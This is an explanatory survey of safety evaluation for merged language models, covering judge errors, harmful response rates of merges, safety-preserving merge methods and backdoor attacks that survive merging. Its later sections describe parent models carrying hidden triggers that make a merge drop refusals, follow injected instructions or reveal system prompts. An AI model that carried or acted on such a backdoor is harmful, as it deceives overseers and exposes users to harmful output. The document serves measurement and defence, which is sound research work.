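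The subject and language of a response can also affect whether a language model judges it harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found language models better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. These models also gave inconsistent verdicts on paraphrases and translations of the same response. Both problems could arise when judging a merge of finance and Thai models, like those in the THaLLE-ThaiLLM report.

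Researchers usually check the other judges against human judgement, but human labellers also need a definition of harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers looked for willingness to comply, so instructions for a crime could count as harmful even if they would not work. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing information. A confident but useless recipe might therefore count fully under the first standard and only partly under StrongREJECT.

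That study is the harshest recent assessment of automated judges. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models to plain requests and several attacks. An automated StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of the responses as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests.

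The way the researchers chose the responses helps explain why this result differs from Souly and colleagues' comparison, in which the classifier did well. They labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals, and one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The result shows that judges do badly on difficult cases, not that they are wrong about half of all responses. They would probably do much better in a test with one response to each plain request.

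Using a panel of judges does not reliably prevent errors. For some requests in the study, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong according to the human labels.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often the judge makes mistakes, simple algebra can correct the measured rate. The true positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a test should find on average:

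observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the judge labels 12% of responses harmful, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. In a test of 1,000 requests, about 82 responses would be harmful. The judge would flag 74 of them and about 46 of the 918 harmless responses, for a total of 120.

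*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a different correction. It multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the example, precision is 74 out of 120, or about 62%, so the corrected rate is 7.4%. This is lower than 8.2% because it leaves out the eight harmful responses the judge missed.

The formula is sensitive to its inputs. With the same observed rate of 12%, a false positive rate of 2% gives a corrected rate of 11.4%, while one of 8% gives 4.9%, which would meet a 5% limit. The correction becomes almost useless when a judge performs close to chance. If the true positive rate is 55% and the false positive rate is 45%, a one-point change in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

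Correcting an observed harmful response rate with error rates from someone else's test can also give an impossible result. Eiras and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 22% and a true positive rate of 88% for HarmBench's classifier. Using these to correct an observed rate of 12% gives a "true" rate of about −15%, probably because their harmless examples were harder to judge than the plain refusals that make up most of a safe model's responses.

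The same judge can have different error rates for different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful responses 50% of the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge labels 46% of responses harmful for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply true and false positive rates of 76% and 16% for the first system and 90% and 30% for the second. If the first were a parent model and the second a merge, the merge would appear 14 points worse even though their actual rates were the same.

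The formula above also assumes one response per request. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses to the same request. A tester who counts requests with at least one flagged response has to validate the whole counting procedure, including how it selects responses.

The safest remedy is to have people label a random sample of responses from the merged model and from each parent, including responses that the judge did not flag. A confidence interval for the corrected rate should include the uncertainty in the estimates of the judge's error rates.

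### Incoherent merges and judges used twice

A merged model can write nonsense if its parents or coefficients are poorly chosen. A keyword check counts nonsense as harmful because it contains no refusal. The StrongREJECT rubric scores it zero, and a safety classifier will probably label it safe. Hammoud and colleagues equate safe outputs with refusals, but an output that a classifier labels safe may be nonsense instead.

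Testers can avoid this by sorting responses into refusals, harmful help and neither. Suppose a merged model responds to 1,000 requests with 680 refusals, 20 harmful responses and 300 incoherent ones. Its harmful response rate is only 2%, but the model is broken. Among the 700 coherent responses the rate is 2.9%, which is closer to what users might see if a later version fixed the incoherence.

Another problem is using the same judge to make a merge and to test it. Hammoud and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to pick out refusals, chose merging coefficients that made the merged model reproduce those refusals, and scored the result with Llama Guard 2. They tuned and tested on separate prompts, which helps. But if the classifier wrongly accepts some kind of harmful answer, the tuning may favour such answers and the test will count them as safe.

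*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) penalises a merge if its Alignment Quality Index falls too low, then reports a better index as one of its results. The index measures how cleanly a model's internal activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, so it does not count harmful responses. The paper's results for toxicity and for a language-model judge are more informative, because the merging method did not target those measures.

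Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3 both to write persuasive versions of the requests and to judge the responses. Qwen3 counted 52.7% of the attacks as successful, while the fine-tuned classifier counted 6.7%. Using the same model for both tasks could have a large effect, but the two judges also differ in other ways, so it may explain only part of the gap. The final test of a merge should use a judge that was not used to choose the coefficients, along with a sample of human labels.

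### Reporting over-refusal and ability

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, tests for over-refusal. Suppose a parent model responds harmfully to 6% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of the harmless requests in such a test, while the merged model responds harmfully to 2% and refuses 40%. The merged model has the better harmful response rate, but this may be because it refuses any request that contains an alarming word.

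A keyword check is less misleading for harmless requests than for harmful ones, because refusal is the outcome being measured. It still misses a model that changes the subject without saying no, and it counts nonsense as a helpful answer. Harmless requests that contain alarming words can also expose faults in a judge, since those words may cause it to flag a harmless answer. JailbreakBench included 100 harmless XSTest examples in the data it used to compare judges.

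A model may fail to give harmful help only because it has become worse at everything, so its general ability matters too. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless MMLU questions and found that those best at overcoming refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's score the most. Merging could likewise remove a model's refusals while reducing its ability enough to hide their loss. Fine-tuning that later restored the ability would then make the model dangerous.

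Hammoud and colleagues report accuracy in science or biology alongside their safety score, which partly guards against this. However, their ability tests are multiple choice, and a model can choose well among given options while writing poor long answers. Harmful help is usually a long answer, so the ability test should include some harmless tasks that need one, such as writing repair instructions.

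## Does merging make a model more likely to give harmful responses?

Merging can make a model more likely to give harmful responses, but the choice of parent models usually matters more than the merging. When every parent reliably refuses harmful requests, the merged model usually does too. When one parent is weak at refusing them, the merged model tends to be safer than the worst parent but less safe than the best. A few merged models have been less safe than all their parents. The clearest cases come from a 2024 study in which one parent was already weak at refusing and the researchers tuned the merging coefficients for expert knowledge alone.

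### The study behind the warning

Hammoud and colleagues describe their study, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", as the first to evaluate the alignment of merged models. Later papers cite it as evidence that merging harms safety. The researchers merged Mistral with MAmmoTH, the science and mathematics model, and Llama 3 with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model. They calculated an alignment score by subtracting the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 2 judged harmful from 100.

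They chose the merging coefficients in three ways. First, they searched through many settings by hand and kept the merge that was most accurate in the expert's field. Second, they used EvoMM, an evolutionary search that tries a batch of settings, keeps the best and then tries new ones close to it. EvoMM scored each merge on how well it reproduced expert answers, for example to biology questions. Third, they ran EvoMM again with refusals of harmful requests added to the answers the merge had to reproduce.

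| Harmful response rate | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Safer parent | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Less safe parent | 35.2% | 51.7% |
| TIES, hand search | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| TIES, tuned on expert answers | 38.4% | 20.2% |
| TIES, tuned on expert answers and refusals | 21.9% | 4.0% |
| SLERP, hand search | 24.9% | 17.7% |
| SLERP, tuned on expert answers | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| SLERP, tuned on expert answers and refusals | 22.4% | 9.3% |

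The three TIES merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH have alignment scores of 72.7, 61.6 and 78.1. The 61.6 is the study's best-known result because it is below both parents' scores (91.5 and 64.8). That merge was less safe than MAmmoTH without being better at science, where its accuracy was slightly lower (52.0% against 53.1%).

The subtitle fits the Mistral results better than the Llama results. OpenBioLLM, one of the Llama parents, gave harmful responses to more than half of the requests, but the hand-searched TIES merge did so for about one in nine. All the Llama merges gave harmful responses less often than their two parents did on average (26.9%). The Mistral merges made without refusal data all gave them more often than their parents' average (21.9%).

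The gap between 38.4% and 35.2% is about 55 responses out of 1,733, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. Hammoud and colleagues found stronger evidence that a merge can be worse than all its parents when they merged three models: Mistral, MAmmoTH and WizardMath, a mathematics model. The parents' harmful response rates were 8.4%, 35.0% and 20.0%. With coefficients tuned only on expert answers, the TIES merge had a rate of 50.9% and the DARE-TIES merge 51.7%. Both rates are at least 15 points above MAmmoTH's, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

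Two effects could explain how a two-parent merge can be worse than both parents. Mistral served as the base in these merges, so the only task vector was MAmmoTH's weights minus Mistral's. In plain addition of task vectors, a coefficient of 0 gives Mistral, 1 gives MAmmoTH, and anything above 1 goes past MAmmoTH. TIES also trims the task vector, which puts the merged model off the straight line between the two. Either effect could make the model refuse less often than MAmmoTH, and the search didn't penalize this because it was scored only on expert answers. The experiments don't show which effect was responsible.

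The quality of the tuning data mattered too. The parent models wrote both the questions and the expert answers. When Hammoud and colleagues used real questions from existing benchmarks instead, the harmful response rate of the expert-tuned Llama merge fell from 20.2% to 10.3%. About half of its harmful responses were therefore due to poor tuning data and were avoidable.

### Do safe parents make an unsafe merge?

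Every merge in this study's main comparisons included MAmmoTH or OpenBioLLM, neither of which was safe. Hammoud and colleagues claim only that merging a set of models that includes a misaligned one can produce a misaligned model, even if some of the others are aligned. The study therefore does not show that merges can be highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe", although Roy and colleagues, who proposed the merging method AlignMerge in December 2025, cite it for that claim.

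Two studies from 2026 included ordinary merges as controls and tested them with plain AdvBench requests. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, by Li and colleagues, no control merge's harmful response rate was more than 1.2 percentage points outside the range of its parents' rates. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* reports average rates near zero across the ten possible pairings of five task-specific models.

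These controls are the most direct evidence on merges of safe parents, and their results are reassuring for plain requests. But an average over ten merges could hide an unsafe merge, and neither set of controls reproduces the conditions that did the most damage in the 2024 study, where a search optimised the merging coefficients only for expert answers.

### What happens when only the parent changes

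Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of the parent models' influence in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They took three instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. They merged each one separately with a mathematics fine-tune and with an "uncensored" model, a public copy with the refusals removed. Using four merging methods and five coefficients, they produced 120 merges.

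Each merge received 400 plain HarmBench requests, and a response counted as harmful only if both HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 flagged it. The table shows the results for plain addition of task vectors at three of the five coefficients.

| Starting model | Alone | Maths, 0.2 | Maths, 0.6 | Maths, 1.0 | Uncensored, 0.2 | Uncensored, 0.6 | Uncensored, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
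| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

With Qwen at a coefficient of 0.6, replacing the maths parent with the uncensored one raised the rate by 36 points. Changing the merging method had much less effect, and at any given coefficient the four methods gave rates within 3.5 points of one another. This is partly because each merge added only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicts between parents to resolve. The choice of method may still matter when several fine-tuned models are merged.

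With only one task vector, adding all of it to the starting model reproduces the fine-tuned model. The last column for each parent, where the coefficient is 1.0, therefore gives the fine-tuned model's own harmful response rate. Fine-tuning on maths raised Mistral's rate from 48.3% to 65.2%, and the merge at a coefficient of 0.6 kept nearly all of that increase, with a rate of 65.0%. No merge made by plain addition had a rate more than 0.3 percentage points above that of its less safe parent.

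Ma and colleagues do not regard the apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama after adding mathematics as a real gain in safety. They attribute most of it to how the judges scored requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

A merge's rate was not always the weighted average of its parents' rates. For the uncensored Llama merge at 0.6, the weighted average was 38.6%, but the measured rate was 30.7%. For the Mistral maths merge at 0.4, the weighted average was 55.1% and the measured rate was 62.0%. A tester who knows both parents' rates can make a rough guess at the merge's rate, but could be wrong by seven or eight percentage points in either direction.

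Ma and colleagues also merged Qwen with other parents at a coefficient of 0.6. A programming fine-tune gave a rate of 24%, and the difference from Qwen's own 19.5% could be due to chance. A fine-tune on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave 28%, which is probably a real increase even though nobody had trained that parent to be unsafe.

A parent model's name can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues tested six public versions of Qwen labeled as uncensored or as having their refusals removed. Five had harmful response rates between 42% and 68%, but the sixth had a rate of 21%, almost the same as the original model's. Testing the parents before a merge takes little effort and is more informative than relying on their names.

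*MergeBench* could have added much more evidence because it compares eight merging methods on eight base models and includes safety as one of five skills. Its developers fine-tuned a safety specialist for each base model and merged it with specialists in instruction following, mathematics, coding and multilingual understanding. They measured safety mainly by the share of harmful requests the model refused, using HarmBench and two other sets, and used XSTest to detect over-refusal.

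However, the main results give only the average retention ratio across all five skills. Merges based on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored between 85.4% and 95.2%, depending on the method. A merge that kept all of its ability in the other four skills but only half of its safety would score 90%, in the middle of that range. The developers have published all 40 specialist models, so other researchers could repeat the merges and report safety separately.

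### Mixing a model with its own base

Some developers merge an instruction-tuned model with its base model, partly because instruction tuning makes models overconfident and merging can correct this. Merging might also weaken the refusal behavior that the model learned during instruction tuning.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made nine merges of each, with the instruction-tuned model's share ranging from 10% to 90%. They scored the merges on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test where a higher score is safer, and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where a lower score is safer.

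| Model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Merge, 50% instruction-tuned | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Merge, 70% instruction-tuned | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Merge, 90% instruction-tuned | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Adding just 10% of the base model removed about two-thirds of the improvement in toxicity scores from instruction tuning for Gemma, and all of it for Qwen. Hazardous-knowledge scores varied by less than three points for Gemma and by about four for Qwen. This makes sense if instruction tuning mostly changes which responses a model tends to give, not the information stored in it.

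The ToxiGen results may not measure how often the models write toxic text, though. ToxiGen was built for detecting hate speech, and Gemma's score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 for every merge up to 50%. Such a constant score would be surprising if the models were writing freely, and may mean that they gave the same answer to almost every question. Some of the decline could therefore come from the models losing the ability to recognise hate speech. Neither test measures refusal, so the sweep doesn't provide a harmful response rate.

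Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "safety floor", meaning that any merge of it with its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Since anyone can already download the base model, they conclude that such a merge adds no new risk.

The paper's table doesn't fully support this claim. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges showed more hazardous knowledge than the base. These differences are small and some could be due to chance, but a claim that something holds "inherently" should account for them.

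The argument also leaves out how useful each model would be to someone seeking harmful help. Gemma's base model follows precise instructions only 19.4% of the time. The merge with 90% instruction-tuned weights does so 76.2% of the time, almost as often as the instruction-tuned model (77.1%). If merging has removed many of the refusals, the merge could give far more practical help than the base model. A company that replaces its instruction-tuned model with the merge should in any case compare those two models.

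The 38.4% rate in the Mistral and MAmmoTH merge is a further reason for doubt, since it shows that a merge can be less safe than both its parents. It is not a direct counterexample because Mistral and MAmmoTH are both fine-tuned models, while Hu and colleagues' claim is about a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Hu and colleagues recommend rigorous safety testing before anyone uses such a merge.

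### Merging to preserve or restore refusals

Several methods use merging to prevent or repair a loss of refusals. The simplest, which Farn and colleagues tested, mixes a fine-tuned model with its earlier version. Ma and colleagues' Mistral results show how much the coefficient can matter. Mathematics training raised the rate from 48.3% to 65.2%. A merge that kept 20% of the change from training lowered it to 51.5%, undoing about four-fifths of the increase, while one that kept 40% lowered it only to 62.0%. This approach needs no extra data or training, but a merge that keeps a fifth of the change may also keep little of the new skill.

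#### Tuning the coefficients on refusals

Hammoud and colleagues tune the merge on both refusals and expert answers, a method they call safety-aware merging. An uncensored model writes the harmful questions, and the refusals come from the parent models' own answers. For the TIES merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM, the method cut the harmful response rate from 20.2% to 4.0%, while accuracy in biology rose from 73.2% to 73.6%.

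The hand-searched merge, with a harmful response rate of 10.7%, is a fairer comparison, because tuning on the generated expert answers had increased that rate. Compared with the hand-searched merge, the method still cut harmful responses by more than half and lowered accuracy by half a point.

The result also depends on the settings. The rate was 11.1% when the researchers gave expert answers as much weight as refusals, and 4.0% at their chosen weight of 0.3. With 200, 500 and 1,000 examples of each kind, the rates were 4.4%, 7.0% and 4.0%. More data should not raise the rate and then lower it, so differences of two or three points between such merges may be noise.

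The method needs at least one parent that refuses reliably, since it discards any harmful question that no parent refused. It also needs a search, which takes more computing power than a single merge. Extending the search from 100 to 200 steps lowered the rate to 2.7% but reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 72.2%.

#### Changing only some layers

*SafeMERGE* (2025) restores safety in a fine-tuned model by merging only some of its layers with those of a safety-aligned model. According to Roy and colleagues, it compares the direction of the fine-tuning change in each layer with the direction of the safety model's change, and merges the layers where the two diverge. It merged 28 LoRA layers in Llama 2, 29 in Llama 3.1 and 34 in the Qwen models. Its developers tested it on models fine-tuned for school mathematics and for medical questions, and reported that it balanced safety and ability better than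 three alternative methods.

Ma and colleagues tested a variant of SafeMERGE on their uncensored Qwen merge. The variant cancels the fine-tuning change in selected layers, in this case 57 of 339. The harmful response rate fell from 46.0% to 16.5%, slightly below the original Qwen's 19.5%, and accuracy on school mathematics was 81%, compared with 80% before the repair. This is useful independent support, but it covers only one merge.

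#### Removing the unsafe direction

Ma and colleagues' own method, SubSafe-Merge, removes part of the task vector instead of whole layers. They subtract the weights of a copy without refusals from the original model's weights, which gives an estimate of the directions in which the weights control refusal. They then delete the part of the new parent's task vector that lies in those directions:

merged weights = starting weights + coefficient × (task vector − its part in the refusal directions)

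Suppose a task vector has only two entries, 3 and 4, and refusal depends only on the first. The method changes the first entry to 0 and leaves the second at 4. The overlap is the share of the original vector's squared length that lies in the refusal direction, here 9 out of 25, or 36%.

In the uncensored Qwen merge, the overlap was about 99%, and the method reduced the harmful response rate from 46.0% to 18.2%. But this was close to a guaranteed success, because the researchers had estimated the refusal directions from a copy made in the same way as the uncensored parent. When they used parents whose makers had removed refusals by other means, the repair was partial or failed:

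| Parent merged into Qwen at 0.6 | Overlap | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored, same technique | 99% | 46% | 18% |
| Uncensored, different technique | 32% | 62% | 42% |
| Uncensored by further training | 0.1% | 47% | 45% |
| Ordinary Alpaca fine-tune | 3.4% | 28% | 29% |

A low overlap is therefore not evidence that a parent is safe. The parent uncensored by further training had about the same overlap as an ordinary mathematics model, but it answered 63% of harmful requests on its own.

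The LED-Merging method is also meant to reduce conflicts between safety and usefulness in a merge. Ma and colleagues list it and SafeMERGE among methods whose developers tested safety only with fixed prompts on a narrow range of models or skills.

#### AlignMerge

AlignMerge chooses the merged weights by balancing three aims. They should stay close to the parents, avoid moving in directions to which safe behaviour is sensitive, and keep the Alignment Quality Index above a minimum. Roy and colleagues combine these as:

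total penalty = distance from the parents + a × movement in sensitive directions + b × (shortfall in the index)²

The numbers *a* and *b* set the importance of the last two aims. For example, if the minimum is 0.855 and a merge scores 0.84, the shortfall is 0.015 and its square is 0.000225. A merge that scores above the minimum receives no penalty.

Roy and colleagues merged an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with a safety-trained version and specialist models. They report toxicity rates, not harmful response rates.

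| Llama 3 8B model | Toxicity rate | Usefulness compared with the reference specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained parent | 6.1% | −7.3 |
| Two specialist parents | 25.8% and 24.1% | 0 and +0.6 |
| Simple average | 22.7% | −0.5 |
| TIES | 17.6% | −1.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8% | −1.6 |
| MergeAlign | 10.5% | −1.3 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | −0.1 |

Roy and colleagues use the name "MergeAlign" for tuning coefficients on synthetic safety data, a method they credit to Hammoud and colleagues. All the merges fall between the safety-trained parent and the less safe specialist in safety, so these results also provide no example of safe parents producing an unsafe merge.

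Removing the penalty on sensitive directions raised AlignMerge's toxicity rate to 14.7%, and removing the minimum for the index raised it to 13.9%. Both parts therefore seem to help, though the method's own developers made the comparison. AlignMerge also requires a safety-trained parent and safety prompts to identify the sensitive directions, which it does using Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's outputs depend on each weight. MergeBench found that Fisher merging, an older method that uses the same measure, needed about as much memory as full fine-tuning. AlignMerge may need less because it uses an approximation for the safety directions.

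Even simple merging methods can take a long time to use when someone has to choose the settings. MergeBench tried 30 combinations each for TIES and DARE and 10 for plain addition of task vectors, and found that testing the candidates could take longer than merging them. Choosing coefficients for safety adds a safety test for every candidate.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the parent models explain much of the disagreement. The studies with alarming results merged in models that already answered many harmful requests, while the AdvBench controls with rates near zero started from aligned models. Ma and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they changed the parent model while keeping the requests, judges, merging method and coefficient fixed.

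Coefficients also have a large effect. Hammoud and colleagues merged the same two models with TIES and got harmful response rates from 21.9% to 38.4%, depending on how they tuned the settings. In Ma and colleagues' uncensored Qwen merges, the rate rose from 26.8% to 60.3% as the coefficient rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

Differences in the requests and the judge probably explain some of the remaining variation, but nobody has separated their effects. Mistral's harmful response rate was 8.5% on BeaverTails requests in Hammoud and colleagues' study and 48.3% on HarmBench in Ma and colleagues' study. The studies also used different versions of Mistral and different judges. The judge alone could matter a good deal, since Ma and colleagues found harmful response rates 10 to 40 percentage points higher with Llama Guard 3 than with HarmBench's classifier.

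Some explanations for merges that are worse than every parent have not been tested. The search may have chosen coefficients that were too extreme, trimming may have removed changes that support refusal, or changes from different parents may have interfered with one another. Differences in the models' training could also make some refusals more fragile, which might be why adding mathematics increased harmful responses in Mistral but not in Qwen or Llama. Ma and colleagues suggest that the reason is Mistral's weaker initial safety training, but only one of their three models had weak safety training.

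Researchers also don't know whether two safe parents can produce a clearly unsafe merge when the coefficients are tuned for ability alone. They could take two parents that rarely give harmful responses on AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench, merge them at many coefficients, including those that maximise accuracy, and test every merge on all three sets with the same judges. Repeating the merges with a less safe parent added would show how much of the damage in the 2024 study came from the parent and how much from the tuning.

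## How is backdoor attack success measured in a merged model, and what has been found?

A merged model can refuse every plain harmful request and still have a backdoor, so a harmful response rate measured only on plain requests can miss it. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 120 harmful requests to a merge of two Qwen models, one of which came from a simulated attacker. The merged model refused them all. When the researchers added the attacker's trigger phrase to the same requests, 115 of the 120 responses contained no refusal.

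Testers use the backdoor attack success rate (ASR) to check a merged model for backdoors. ASR is a fraction, and testers have to decide which inputs to count in it and what to compare it with.

### What counts as a success

In a classification task, the attacker usually wants the model to give a particular label, called the target, whenever the trigger appears:

ASR = triggered inputs that the model gives the target label / triggered inputs whose true label is something else

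The denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) leaves out inputs that already belong to the target label, because a correct answer to one of them would look like a successful attack. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify reviews as positive, and the test set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews. The tester adds the trigger to the 500 negative ones. If the model classifies 460 of them as positive, the ASR is 92%. Including the positive reviews could raise it to 96%.

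When the model writes free text, the attacker may want it to stop refusing:

ASR = triggered harmful requests answered harmfully / all triggered harmful requests

This version needs a judge, so it has all the difficulties of measuring a harmful response rate. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any response other than a refusal as a success. Chen and colleagues also use a keyword check for their main results, though they report a language model's judgements as well. Both methods may count useless answers as harmful.

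An attacker may want an outcome that a judge of harmful text would not flag. In the worked example of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger makes a small model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests, such as that Quito is the capital of Peru. *RogueMerge* (2026) covers a wider range of outcomes than most merging studies. Its four kinds of attack include following injected instructions and revealing system prompts. A tester has to choose an outcome before measuring ASR, and an ASR of zero for one outcome does not rule out success on the others.

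### Three comparisons every ASR needs

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without three other measurements: how often the same outcome occurs without the trigger, how often the trigger produces it in a control merge, and how well the merged model performs its ordinary tasks.

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a suspect merge and to a control merge, first without the trigger and then with it.

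| Harmful responses | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect merge | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| Control merge | 5% | 6% | 1 point |

The suspect merge has an ASR of 40%, but it also answers 35% of the requests harmfully without any trigger, so its main fault is a general safety failure that affects every user. The control merge's rates are low, which points to the suspect parent as the source. If they had been 34% and 38%, the other parents or the merging settings would be the more likely cause.

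Even the five-point difference may be due to chance. The two rates amount to 70 harmful responses without the trigger and 80 with it. Because both tests use the same requests, the tester can count how many requests got a harmful response in only one of them. If 20 got one only with the trigger and 10 only without it, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten.

The four rates can be combined into one estimate of what the planted trigger adds:

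backdoor effect = (suspect with trigger − suspect without) − (control with trigger − control without)

This is 5 − 1 = 4 points in the example. For one of Chen and colleagues' Llama merges, made with TIES, it is (92.5 − 16.7) − (3.3 − 2.5), or 75 points, which indicates a strong backdoor. The suspect merge was also less safe without the trigger, failing to refuse 20 of the 120 requests, compared with three for the control merge. Chen and colleagues describe their merged models as keeping their general safety because none of the failure rates without the trigger reached 18%, but a tester who had only the plain requests would still have had good reason for suspicion.

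Chen and colleagues' control merges appear to use the unmodified starting model in place of the attacker's parent model. A better substitute would be a model fine-tuned for the same purpose but without a backdoor. Fine-tuning can itself weaken refusals, and a comparison with the unmodified model could wrongly attribute that loss to the backdoor.

Ordinary performance shows whether anybody would use the model. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) compare the accuracy of a merge that contains a backdoored parent with that of a merge made only from clean parents, and consider an attack successful when the ASR is high and the two accuracies are close. Yuan and colleagues report that LoBAM, an attack designed for image models, reached an ASR of 100% in merged language models at a strong setting but failed this test. The parent model scored 0% on its intended task, and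 the merge's accuracy at detecting hate speech fell from 85.8% to 60.8%.

### Why merging can weaken a backdoor

A backdoor is part of one parent's task vector, so merging multiplies it by the same coefficient as everything else that parent learned. Researchers call the resulting loss of strength dilution. Pawlak and colleagues isolate the backdoor's part of the task vector by subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored model fine-tuned for the same task, and they call the difference a backdoor vector. A merge with a coefficient of 0.3 reduces the backdoor vector to 30% of its original size.

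The ASR does not fall in proportion to the merging coefficient, because the model chooses the label with the higher score. Suppose the correct label leads by 4 points on one input, and the trigger adds 10 points to the attacker's label in the original parent. If this effect shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, the trigger adds 5 points at a coefficient of 0.5, so the attack succeeds, but only 3 points at 0.3, so it fails. If the attack starts to succeed at similar coefficients for many inputs, a small change in the coefficient can change the ASR a lot.

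Pawlak and colleagues found that increasing the scale of a backdoor vector in image models sharply raised the attack success rate (ASR), while accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. Someone who chose the scaling coefficient by accuracy alone could therefore activate a backdoor without noticing.

The number of parent models affects each parent's coefficient in some merging methods but not in others. Simple averaging gives each of six parents a coefficient of about 0.17. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, note that plain addition of task vectors commonly uses 0.3 however many parents there are. With six parents, a backdoor could therefore enter the merged model at almost twice the strength under addition as under averaging.

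The other parent models can also change a backdoor's effect. Pawlak and colleagues found that adding the backdoor vector from one attack often raised the ASR of another, even when the triggers appeared in different parts of the image. The effect was weaker when the attacks had different target labels or came from different tasks. Testing two compromised parents separately may therefore understate the danger of merging them.

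### Attacks that survive merging

Zhang and colleagues were the first to study backdoors in merged models. They worked with image classifiers based on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and assumed that the attacker supplies one parent but doesn't control the merge. Existing attacks that worked well on a single model had an ASR below 20% after merging, which the researchers attributed to dilution. Their own attack, designed to work at both small and large coefficients, had an ASR above 90%.

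They also showed that a backdoor can affect a task the attacker did not supply. In one scenario, the attacker provides a model that recognises everyday objects, and another contributor provides one that recognises traffic signs. After the merge, the trigger makes the model identify other traffic signs as stop signs. A tester should therefore try a suspected trigger on every task the merged model performs, including those from trusted parent models.

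Some older attacks do survive merging. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested TrojVit, an image-model attack that was not designed for merging. They merged two backdoored models with four clean ones by simple averaging. The ASR was still 86.2% on one affected task and 100% on the other, compared with 42.1% and 24.4% for clean models given the same triggers. The difference from Zhang and colleagues' result may be partly due to merging two backdoored models instead of one.

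Yang and colleagues also report that backdoors spread to tasks with clean parents. On a task of reading house numbers, the ASR was 36.2% in the clean parent and 73.2% in the averaged merge. Part of this increase may come from ordinary mistakes, since a model that makes more of them will give the attacker's label more often by accident. The merge's ordinary accuracy on the task was only 66.0%, compared with 96.3% for the parent. A control merge of six clean parents would have separated the effect of these mistakes from that of the backdoors.

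#### Merge Hijacking

Yuan and colleagues extended this research to language models with their attack, Merge Hijacking, which they tested on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. In the main experiments, each merge combined three models: one fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, one to judge whether a passage answers a question, and one to detect hate speech. The attacker supplied only the paraphrase model, and wanted the merged model to output a fixed, unrelated word. The test used up to 500 inputs per task.

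The researchers used plain addition of task vectors and three methods that drop some entries from them: Model Breadcrumbs, DARE and DELLA. The table gives the ASR for Llama.

| Merging method | Paraphrases | Questions and answers | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 92.6% | 92.2% | 91.8% |
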